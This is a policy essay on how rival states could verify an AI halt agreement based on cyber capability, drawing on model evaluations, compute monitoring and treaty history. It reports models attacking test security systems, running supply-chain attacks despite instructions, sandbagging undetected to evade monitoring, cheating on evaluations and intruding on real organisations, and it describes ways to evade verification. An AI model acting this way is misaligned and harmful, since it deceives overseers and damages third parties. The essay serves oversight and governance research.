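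Two testers, OpenAI and AISI, have ranked the same pair of models in opposite orders, although both were measuring how the models behaved rather than what they were able to do. In OpenAI's test, a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did. AISI then ran a simulation in which models could mount a supply-chain attack by planting malicious code in software that other people would install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

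The two tests created different temptations, so neither result disproves the other. AISI also cautioned that the models might have noticed they were in a simulation. For a capability threshold, Astra's 29.2% shows that it could complete the attack in AISI's simulated setting, but GPT-5.5's zero doesn't show that GPT-5.5 was unable to.

### How a tester's effort changes the result

A developer can make almost any model look weak by putting little effort into testing it. If OpenAI had stopped its browser test after 24 hours, it could have reported truthfully that GPT-6 Astra had failed. If AISI had ended its Zero Energy runs after 40 hours, Astra would have failed at least half of them.

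More computing power has a similar effect. Each run on The Last Ones was limited to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. AISI has since found that raising such limits changes both the measured ability of models and the apparent speed of progress. OpenAI therefore describes its own results as a lower bound.

The developer also chooses how to count refusals. Astra refused many of the questions on one of OpenAI's biology tests. It scored 63% when refusals counted as failures and 90% when they counted as successes. OpenAI treated 80% as a warning sign and used the higher score as a precaution. A developer that wanted to avoid a halt could have used the lower score and still published an accurate number.

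A developer can use these methods to understate a model's ability without lying. A more determined developer could train a model to do badly whenever it seemed to be taking a test, and inspecting the model's written reasoning might not expose this. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

Developers also have reasons to exaggerate their models' capabilities. A high score attracts customers and investors, and a government may want a rival to think its AI is formidable. If a halt applied to both sides, the side that was behind might claim to have crossed the threshold to stop the leader. The easiest ways to exaggerate are to publish the best of many runs or to train the model on the benchmark's answers. Models also sometimes inflate results on their own by cheating, which AISI has found in all of its cyber capability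 evaluations.

Exaggeration is easier to catch than understatement, because others can run a successful exploit. Anthropic ran its models on ExploitBench and gave all the results and transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified them. This helps confirm that the exploits worked. It can't rule out that a person helped, but it makes a false claim take much more work. No comparable check exists when a developer reports a failure. Even if the transcripts of a hundred failed runs are genuine, the model might have succeeded with a better harness or on the next attempt.

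### Why a costly admission deserves more weight

A treaty party can still learn something from what a developer says about its own tests if it considers what the developer stood to lose or gain by saying it. Suppose, with invented numbers and the 30% starting estimate used before, that a developer over the threshold would announce that it was over half the time. If the announcement delayed a valuable product, a developer below the threshold might make it only 2% of the time. The likelihood ratio would be 25, and the announcement would raise the estimate to 91%. If the announcement cost nothing and brought in customers, a developer below the threshold might make it 30% of the time. The ratio would be 1.7, and the estimate would rise to only 42%.

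OpenAI's statements about Astra fell between these cases. Besides the August pause in some internal work, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities, and warned that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. These were real burdens, but the two-week training pause was a response to the Hugging Face break-in and would presumably have happened without the Critical label. OpenAI also benefits from the publicity of being the first company with a Critical model.

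OpenAI didn't have to stop for long, so its openness is a poor guide to what developers would do under a treaty. Heavier penalties make an admission more credible but a denial less informative. If an admission meant an indefinite halt, perhaps only 5% of developers over the threshold would make one, and almost none below it would (say 0.1%). An admission would then raise the estimated chance that a developer is over the threshold from 30% to about 96%, but a denial would lower it only to 29%.

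### Testing a rival's released models

A state that can run a model itself doesn't need to rely on the developer's word about it. The best public example is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), in which Britain's AISI compared Chinese open-weight models with leading closed ones. AISI gave the models 70 separate hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and also ran them on its simulated networks.

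On the separate tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months before its release, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months before its own. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best at hacking. In 2025, AISI measured gaps of six to ten months.

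A single figure for how far a country lags can mislead a treaty party. DeepSeek V4-Pro was closer to the frontier in individual skills, which matter most for discovery, than in long attacks. AISI couldn't always tell whether a model stalled in a long attack because it lacked hacking skill or lost track of the plan. A gap in months also doesn't show how much models improved in those months. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 but performed at the level of models from before April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made two of the largest jumps AISI has seen. AISI warned that its figures don't predict how soon open models will match those jumps.

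The Chinese models' safeguards hardly affected the tests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI asked again. A full run on the simulated network cost an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus, so any state with a capable laboratory could afford hundreds of runs. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't adapt its setup to get the most out of them, which a worried rival would want to do.

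The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has also tested a Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with AISI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading American models. K3 helped with exploits and attacks without refusing.

A Chinese institute would find it harder to test American models in the same way, because the strongest ones are closed and buyers get them with their safeguards on. AISI's Zero Energy results came from a pre-release version with safeguards disabled. OpenAI responded that the public version has stricter safeguards and that customers need extra vetting for wider access, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. A Chinese institute that bought the public version therefore couldn't have repeated AISI's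 test.

A country whose companies publish their models' parameters reveals much more than one whose companies sell access. If a rival's test of an open model could set off a halt, a developer near the threshold would have a good reason to keep its next model closed. Publishing also reveals only the models a developer chooses to release, and the developer may be using a better one internally.

### Outside evaluators

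An outside evaluator with the developer's cooperation can see much more. AISI has tested models before release since at least 2024, when it and its American counterpart examined Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Developers let it test with some safety filters off, which ordinary customers cannot do. When OpenAI first warned about Astra, it promised to work with government agencies to test the model's capabilities.

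These arrangements are voluntary and usually cover a particular model for a limited time. An embedded evaluator would work inside the developer throughout training. It could test intermediate versions, choose its own tasks, and see whether the developer had abandoned a test early or was using a stronger model than the one submitted for testing. It would depend less than Irregular and AISI do on the developer to tell it which models exist, although the developer could still hide a project from it.

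Who evaluates a model matters as much as what access they have. Beijing has little reason to accept Britain's assurance that an American model is safe, because Britain is an American ally. Beijing has more reason to believe AISI when it reports that an American model is dangerous, as it did with Zero Energy, because an ally trying to protect an American developer wouldn't invent that finding. Joint tests by rivals would be more convincing whether they found a model safe or dangerous. AISI and CAISI already work together, and an international network of institutes met in Seoul in July 2026 to discuss good practice in testing. Agreeing on methods is a useful start, but admitting a rival's testers to a laboratory would be a much bigger step.

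Outside testing also carries risks. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine test with internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how AI agents had been acting against real people and organisations without permission. AISI later identified one of the models as Mythos 5 and tightened its own security. If this happened while one rival was testing the other's model, the victim might reasonably take it for an attack by either state. Zero Energy ran with the internet off, a sensible minimum precaution for any joint test.

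### Proof that the stated model took the test

A developer could cheat by giving evaluators a weaker model and calling it the best one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) splits the problem into three parts: making sure the evaluators test the right model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and having tests that work.

For the first two, they propose trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that run only code both sides have approved and keep each side's secrets from the other. The developer would load the model into one, and the chip would compute a hash of the model's parameters, like the hashes Anthropic uses to commit to undisclosed findings. The chip would sign the hash and the test results with a secret key, so the rival could check that the results came from that exact model. If the copies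 the developer uses every day have the same hash, the evaluators have tested the model in use.

Two problems remain even if this works perfectly. An unreleased model may have no everyday use to compare with, so the rival has to connect the tested copy to a particular training run, which requires some monitoring of the developer's computers. And the hash identifies the model on the chip but doesn't rule out the developer having a better one elsewhere.

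The hardware isn't ready for this use either. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing AI chips were secure enough against a well-resourced state, which might extract the secret key and use it to sign anything. They also thought the science of evaluation was too immature to verify many important properties, however secure the chips became. Zero Energy suggests the second concern was justified, because the people who built the test badly misjudged how long it would last.

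Some of their other suggestions don't depend on new chips. They argue that physical access can often replace technical solutions, and that interviews and whistleblower programmes would probably work for many kinds of claim. An engineer can reveal the existence of a hidden model, which tests of the declared model would miss. Whether an engineer would dare to do so depends heavily on the country.

### Secrecy

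A developer's most obvious objection is that a rival's evaluators would steal its model or methods. Testing through a protected interface partly answers this, because evaluators need to run the model but not to copy its parameters or read its training code. Scher and Thiergart also discuss a data centre that both sides trust, though they consider it hard to achieve. A developer would find embedded evaluators harder to accept, because people who work in a laboratory for months will learn things that no interface would show them. Evaluators from a third country might reduce that fear if both sides could agree on the country.

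Cyber tests are particularly difficult to check because their results can be weapons. If a developer demonstrates a model's skill by having it break into a current browser, a rival that checks the proof receives a zero-day. Testing on old flaws or purpose-built networks avoids most of this problem but is less realistic. A protected chip could output only whether the exploit worked, but the rival would have to trust that result without seeing the exploit.

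The tests may also need to stay secret. A developer that sees the tasks in advance can train its model to fail them, but it will be reluctant to run a rival's unseen code on its machines. To address both problems, the developer could first publish a hash of its model, and only then would the rival reveal the tasks for approval. Any later change to the model would change the hash, so the developer couldn't train it on those tasks undetected. The developer could still have trained the model beforehand to underperform on anything that looks like a test.

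A government may refuse to let outsiders examine a military model. Testing with secure chips or neutral evaluators doesn't solve this problem, because it covers only the models a state declares. A state could submit every commercial model for testing and pass honestly while its armed forces used a stronger one.

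## Choosing a halt trigger that a rival could check

A state can choose not to declare its best model, so the trigger in a halt agreement should depend as little as possible on what that state chooses to show. Drafters have four main options, which they can combine: a capability level that each party declares, an event that outsiders can observe, a limit on computing power, and a duty to report incidents. The table gives an invented wording for each.

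| Trigger | Example of a clause | Who has the evidence first | When it could take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared capability | A party whose model can exploit new flaws in hardened software says so and stops training it | The developer | During training |
| Observable event | A party halts if investigators trace an autonomous intrusion to its model, or if its AI is credited with 500 new flaws in a month | Victims and software makers | After the model is in use |
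| Compute limit | No party trains a model with more than a set number of operations | The data centre's operator | Before or during training |
| Duty to notify | A party reports any unauthorised intrusion by its AI within 72 hours, and halts until it has explained the cause | The developer or the victim | After an incident |

### A declared capability level

A capability trigger directly targets the danger. It can stop training before the model has attacked anyone, and it doesn't need rewriting whenever developers learn to train models more cheaply. It also doesn't stop a huge training run if the resulting model can't hack well. OpenAI's handling of Astra shows that a developer can test for a capability level, announce the result and pause some work because of it.

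The party under suspicion holds the evidence, and an admission would have far worse consequences under a treaty than it did for OpenAI, so a denial would be weak evidence. A treaty party would want someone it trusts to run the tests.

That requires much of the same verification work as a compute limit. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that most of the work is the same whatever the rule, because inspectors must establish which models, data and code a developer used before they can test anything. They also point out that verifying a score is below a threshold doesn't show that the threshold was set at the right level. For example, OpenAI's experts and Irregular disagreed over how well Astra handled hardened targets, even though they were cooperating.

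### An observable event

A developer can't stop a foreign victim from keeping logs, so an event trigger can work even when the developer denies having a dangerous model or doesn't know what its model has done. In July, OpenAI went several days without knowing what its model had done. An event trigger is also easier to defend in public, because a government can point to a break-in at a named company instead of a score on a test that few voters have heard of.

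But the trigger can't take effect until a model is good enough to attack, and investigators then have to work out whose model it was. Outsiders have rarely done that without the developer's help.

A trigger based on the number of AI discoveries would be slower still. If an agreement had set it at 300 CVE records from Anthropic's open-source search, it would not have been reached by 2 November 2026, when Anthropic's dashboard showed 230, almost seven months after the company announced Mythos Preview. A lower number would take effect sooner, but it would also apply to companies such as AISLE, which finds flaws with other developers' models and may have nothing to halt.

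### A limit on computing power

Compute is easier to observe than skill because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and a large building. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to check a limit, five of which need no permission from the other side. The table pairs each of these five with the paper's suggested evasion.

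| Method | What it might reveal | How a party could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | Cooling equipment and waste heat | Build underground, or pump the heat into a lake or the sea |
| Energy monitoring | Power use typical of a large group of chips | Disguise the demand, or build inside a power plant |
| Customs records | A surge in chip imports | Make chips at home, or use older ones |
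| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of AI hardware | Buy through shell companies |
| Whistleblowers | Projects that nobody declared | Keep the staff small and isolated |

An observer could make such an estimate from a site's energy use. A site that draws 100 megawatts for 90 days uses about 7.8 × 10^14 joules. If we assume its chips perform 3 × 10^11 useful operations per joule, the site could have carried out about 2.3 × 10^26 operations. Wasil and colleagues put the largest training runs of 2024 at around 10^25 operations, so the observer could be confident that the site was big enough to train a frontier model.

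The observer couldn't be confident that anyone had trained one there, because the same electricity could have been used to answer customers' questions. And if the chips were twice as efficient as assumed, the total would be 4.7 × 10^26, so a limit of 3 × 10^26 would fall between the two estimates. Wasil and colleagues accept that coarse measurements of this kind may reveal only large violations.

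Closer checks need cooperation. Baker and colleagues separate the task of confirming that declared computing was what the developer claimed from the task of confirming that there was no undeclared computing. In one of their methods, the developer declares its workloads, and inspectors rerun a sample on a computer that both sides trust. The inspectors then add up the computing that all the declared work should have taken and compare it with the total implied by power meters and similar sensors, since a gap suggests hidden work.

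Their full scheme has six largely independent layers. Three use hardware: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and the sensors. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Baker and colleagues expect a determined state could get around the hardware layers until much more research is done. The layers that rely on people could start sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work. The scheme covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

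Even a perfect count of compute would measure the wrong thing if compute stopped tracking hacking ability. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives two reasons to expect this: better algorithms get more ability from the same number of operations, and a model can gain abilities without further training by using more compute on each task. If the training compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year (an invented rate), then after two years a fixed limit would permit a model that once needed nine times as much compute.

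Training compute may become a poor guide to cyber ability sooner than to most other abilities. Mythos Preview kept improving on AISI's simulated network as it used more computing, and small models did surprisingly well in a good harness. A developer can also specialise an existing model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber, and the extra training may use far less compute than a limit set for whole training runs.

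Daley still defends monitoring training compute in the near term, because it can give a warning before the model is finished. He examines an arrangement weaker than a cap, in which each side declares its large training runs in advance and undeclared ones are forbidden. That would suit two states that both fear surprise, but a state that expected a small lead to become permanent would have little reason to join.

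### A duty to report incidents

Notification is the least demanding option because neither side has to reveal a model or admit inspectors. Both also benefit from it, since the victim of an AI that escapes from a test may mistake the incident for a deliberate attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, who writes that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that no attack was under way.

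But a party can report only the incidents it knows about. OpenAI identified itself as the source of the Hugging Face break-in nine days after its agents got in, and the operators of an Australian government portal waited 84 days for a notice. So a 72-hour deadline that starts when the developer discovers the incident would have helped little in either case.

The duty also becomes harder to enforce if a report sets off a halt. Suppose a party that conceals an incident has a 10% chance of being caught, and reporting it would mean a six-month halt. The party does better on average by concealing the incident unless the penalty for concealment is worse than a five-year halt (six months divided by 0.1). If reporting led only to a week of questions, a ten-week penalty would be enough. A duty to notify therefore probably works better when the agreement punishes concealment and treats the incident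 itself leniently, which makes notification a useful source of information but a poor halt trigger.

### What happens to the traces once they have consequences

Those who left the traces described so far had little to lose by leaving them. AI companies advertise the flaws they find because it brings in customers. If the same announcements could stop their training, many companies would not make them.

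This would damage the evidence quickly. In the first invented example, a flood of AI-credited discoveries raised the estimate from 30% to 90%, but only to 52% when the developer was secretive. A halt clause would give every developer over the threshold a reason to be secretive, so using the trigger would weaken the evidence it was chosen for.

How much defenders would lose depends on what the developer hides. The easiest method is to report the flaw without crediting the AI. Users still get their patch, but other companies get less warning of how good AI has become and how fast they will have to patch in future.

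A developer could also stay under a monthly limit by reporting flaws slowly. If it had found 3,000 flaws and the trigger were 500 reports a month, it could report 400 a month, and the software's makers would not learn of the last ones until the eighth month. Worst of all, it could stop reporting. A trigger based on patches would be especially perverse, because it would give a state a reason to leave its own software unpatched.

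Hiding flaws also has drawbacks, and for some developers they are large. A state's banks and hospitals mostly run the same browsers and operating systems as everyone else's, so any flaw it withholds remains unpatched at home. If it withheld 1,000 flaws, others would discover about 58 of them within a year at the rate RAND found in 2017. If AI had raised the rate to a hypothetical 50%, they would discover 500, and some of the finders would be attackers. A state could patch its most important computers privately, but the more widely it distributes a patch, the more likely someone is to compare the new program with the old one and find the flaw.

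An attacker who hides an AI's involvement by slowing it to a human pace gives up some of the AI's advantage, because defenders have much longer to notice the attack. The Hugging Face agents took about 17,600 recorded actions in 108 hours. At one action every five minutes, which a person could keep up, the same sequence would take 61 days. However, an operator can easily get around a clause about attacks "without human direction" by approving each stage with one keystroke.

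The risk of leaving software unpatched therefore gives a company a strong reason to keep reporting flaws, but little reason to keep crediting AI with finding them. It also does little to deter an intelligence service from withholding flaws, since the service already accepts that risk for domestic software whenever it keeps one secret. In China, the law gives the state early knowledge of flaws anyway. An agreement could reduce the harm to reporting by stating that no flaw reported through coordinated disclosure will ever count towards a halt. That would mean giving up the discovery count as a trigger, but the count was already slow and unreliable, and getting flaws patched is worth more.

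### False accusations and staged incidents

An automatic trigger is more likely to cause a mistaken halt the longer it runs and the more parties it covers. If, as before, each innocent party has a 1% chance each year of being wrongly blamed for an intrusion, the chance of at least one mistaken halt in ten years is 18% with two such parties and 63% with ten.

Those figures cover only honest mistakes. A party that is behind has a motive to accuse the leader, and it can plausibly withhold its evidence by saying that disclosure would expose its intelligence sources. The accused party could not then refute the charge, and if one of its own laboratories had lost track of an agent, it could not be sure the charge was false.

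A third party could also stage the incident, such as a state that benefits when two larger ones quarrel or a group that wants all frontier training to stop. The third party can download a Chinese open-weight model or steal API keys for an American one, then tell the agent to follow a known hacking group's public profile. It can also tell the agent to lie about which model it is, which worked in 92% of runs when Pasquini and colleagues tried it.

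Most of those who might stage an intrusion would have to use a public model, though, so one safeguard would be to count an intrusion towards a halt only if it required more ability than any public model has. Investigators would rebuild the victim's network and run the public models against it. If one of them got in, the original intrusion would not prove that the attacker had a secret model.

They would need a fair number of runs, because a public model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing all of ten runs but a 4% chance of failing all of thirty. AISI's runs on simulated networks cost from about a dollar to a few hundred dollars each, which is small compared with the cost of a wrong halt. The replica might differ from the real network in ways that matter, and the safeguard would fail against someone who had stolen an unreleased model.

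The other protection is to make the first consequence mild. Daley recommends a rapid procedure for challenging a suspected violator, followed by graduated consequences such as closer inspection or the loss of market access. Under such a scheme, a party accused of an intrusion traced to it might have to answer questions within days, then submit its models for testing, and halt only if the tests or a refusal justified it. A party framed by a staged incident would then face an inspection rather than a halt to its whole programme.

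Observable events are probably best used to justify questions to a rival, since they are often strong enough for that but too ambiguous to justify halting a country's AI development. However, a party could make accusations just to get its inspectors into a rival's laboratories. The obvious remedy is to limit the number of inspections, but the two sides would have to agree on the limit.

### The 1963 argument over earthquakes

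The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on such a number in early 1963, when they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect underground explosions but couldn't always distinguish them from earthquakes, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. As Daley recounts, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed later that year didn't cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed intrusive checks.

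Neither three nor seven came from seismology. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, argues that instruments can establish how often a method misses a test or raises a false alarm, but a government has to decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

Three governments could share every log and still disagree about whether to halt, because they may differ on how bad a mistaken halt is compared with a missed crossing. If F is the harm from halting when nobody has crossed the threshold, and M is the harm from missing a real crossing, a party should act when its estimated probability of a crossing exceeds F / (F + M). A party that thinks the two errors are equally bad acts above 50%, and one that thinks a mistaken halt is three times as bad waits for 75%. One that thinks a missed crossing is three times as bad acts at 25%, so with the 30% starting estimate used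 in these examples, it would want a halt before seeing any trace.

Opponents of an agreement can exploit the remaining uncertainty. In the test-ban debate, they pointed to cavity decoupling, setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle its seismic signal. The technique was real, but its importance depended on guesses about geology, construction and the other signs a cheat would leave. Opponents chose the guesses that made cheating look easiest. The equivalent objection to an AI halt is that the rival may be hiding a better model, which no amount of evidence can completely rule out.

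Daley thinks these problems make each other worse. Fear of spying leads a state to limit inspections, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Critics use the doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. He suggests designing the monitoring so that the inspected state can check exactly what inspectors have collected, and testing the methods jointly before either side has taken a fixed position. A group of scientific experts did this for nuclear tests and developed ideas that the 1996 comprehensive treaty later used, though the work took two decades.

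AI cyber thresholds are in some ways harder to monitor than underground nuclear tests. A large underground explosion shakes the ground even if the state responsible wants to hide it, whereas a developer can cross an AI threshold without any effect outside its own data centre. Someone could also deliberately fake the signs of a crossed AI threshold, while earthquakes resemble explosions only by accident.

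### The 2015 understanding on commercial theft

A closer precedent dates from September 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies' commercial advantage, or knowingly support such theft. The understanding included no inspections, so outsiders judged compliance by counting intrusions.

The best-known count came from FireEye, an American security company. In June 2016 it reported on 262 network compromises since early 2013 by 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or serving Chinese state interests. The rate of compromises had fallen by about 90% in two years. Taken at face value, that drop would make the agreement the most successful cyber agreement ever made.

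But the decline began in the middle of 2014, more than a year before the announcement. FireEye thought the causes included Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of Chinese hacking, and American pressure, such as the indictment of five Chinese officers in May 2014. The remaining attackers also seemed more selective. Some of the decline may reflect quieter intrusions that FireEye didn't catch, and the count is about as likely to fall if hackers become more careful as if they stop. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the understanding.

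The agreement's wording made compliance harder to judge. The two leaders had renounced theft for commercial advantage but not spying in general, and a victim company's logs don't show what the thief meant to do with the files. An AI agreement that forbade attacks "without human direction" would have the same weakness.

The precedent is still mildly encouraging. Two rivals accepted a rule that neither could properly verify, and intrusions fell, though the cause is unclear. But the rivals risked little by accepting the rule. A state that halts its AI training because of a similar promise could lose much more if the other side cheats.

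### Where the American and Chinese talks stand

Washington and Beijing are discussing notification and some sharing of test methods, but they have announced no trigger for a halt. Their first AI dialogue took place in September 2026 as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At their Washington summit later that month, Xi and Donald Trump agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to continue the dialogue. The American side calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

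The arrangement's most important word, "incident", has no public definition. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether it means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who will be at each end of the line. A treaty party would want the definition to include accidental intrusions by a developer's own agents, since those have been the clearest cases so far.

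The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech on 10 November by Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, who leads the talks for Washington. He said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. Shared testing methods would be a first step towards a capability level that both governments measure in the same way. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article of 24 November, Gilad Abiri similarly proposes that the talks next cover what developers must do before they release a system.

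Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting includes this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. As with the 2015 understanding, an outsider would have to guess from the results what had happened on the other side.

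A joint compute limit would require China to tell the US how many chips it has while the US is trying to restrict its supply. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries objected.

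Trump's position is unclear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites his remark that both leaders want regulations, yet VOA quotes him opposing anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

The two governments set the next session of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Public reports don't make clear whether it took place. Military contacts have continued, including two days of talks in Washington on crisis communication in early November. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported on 3 December that Trump and Xi were days away from their fourth meeting of the year.
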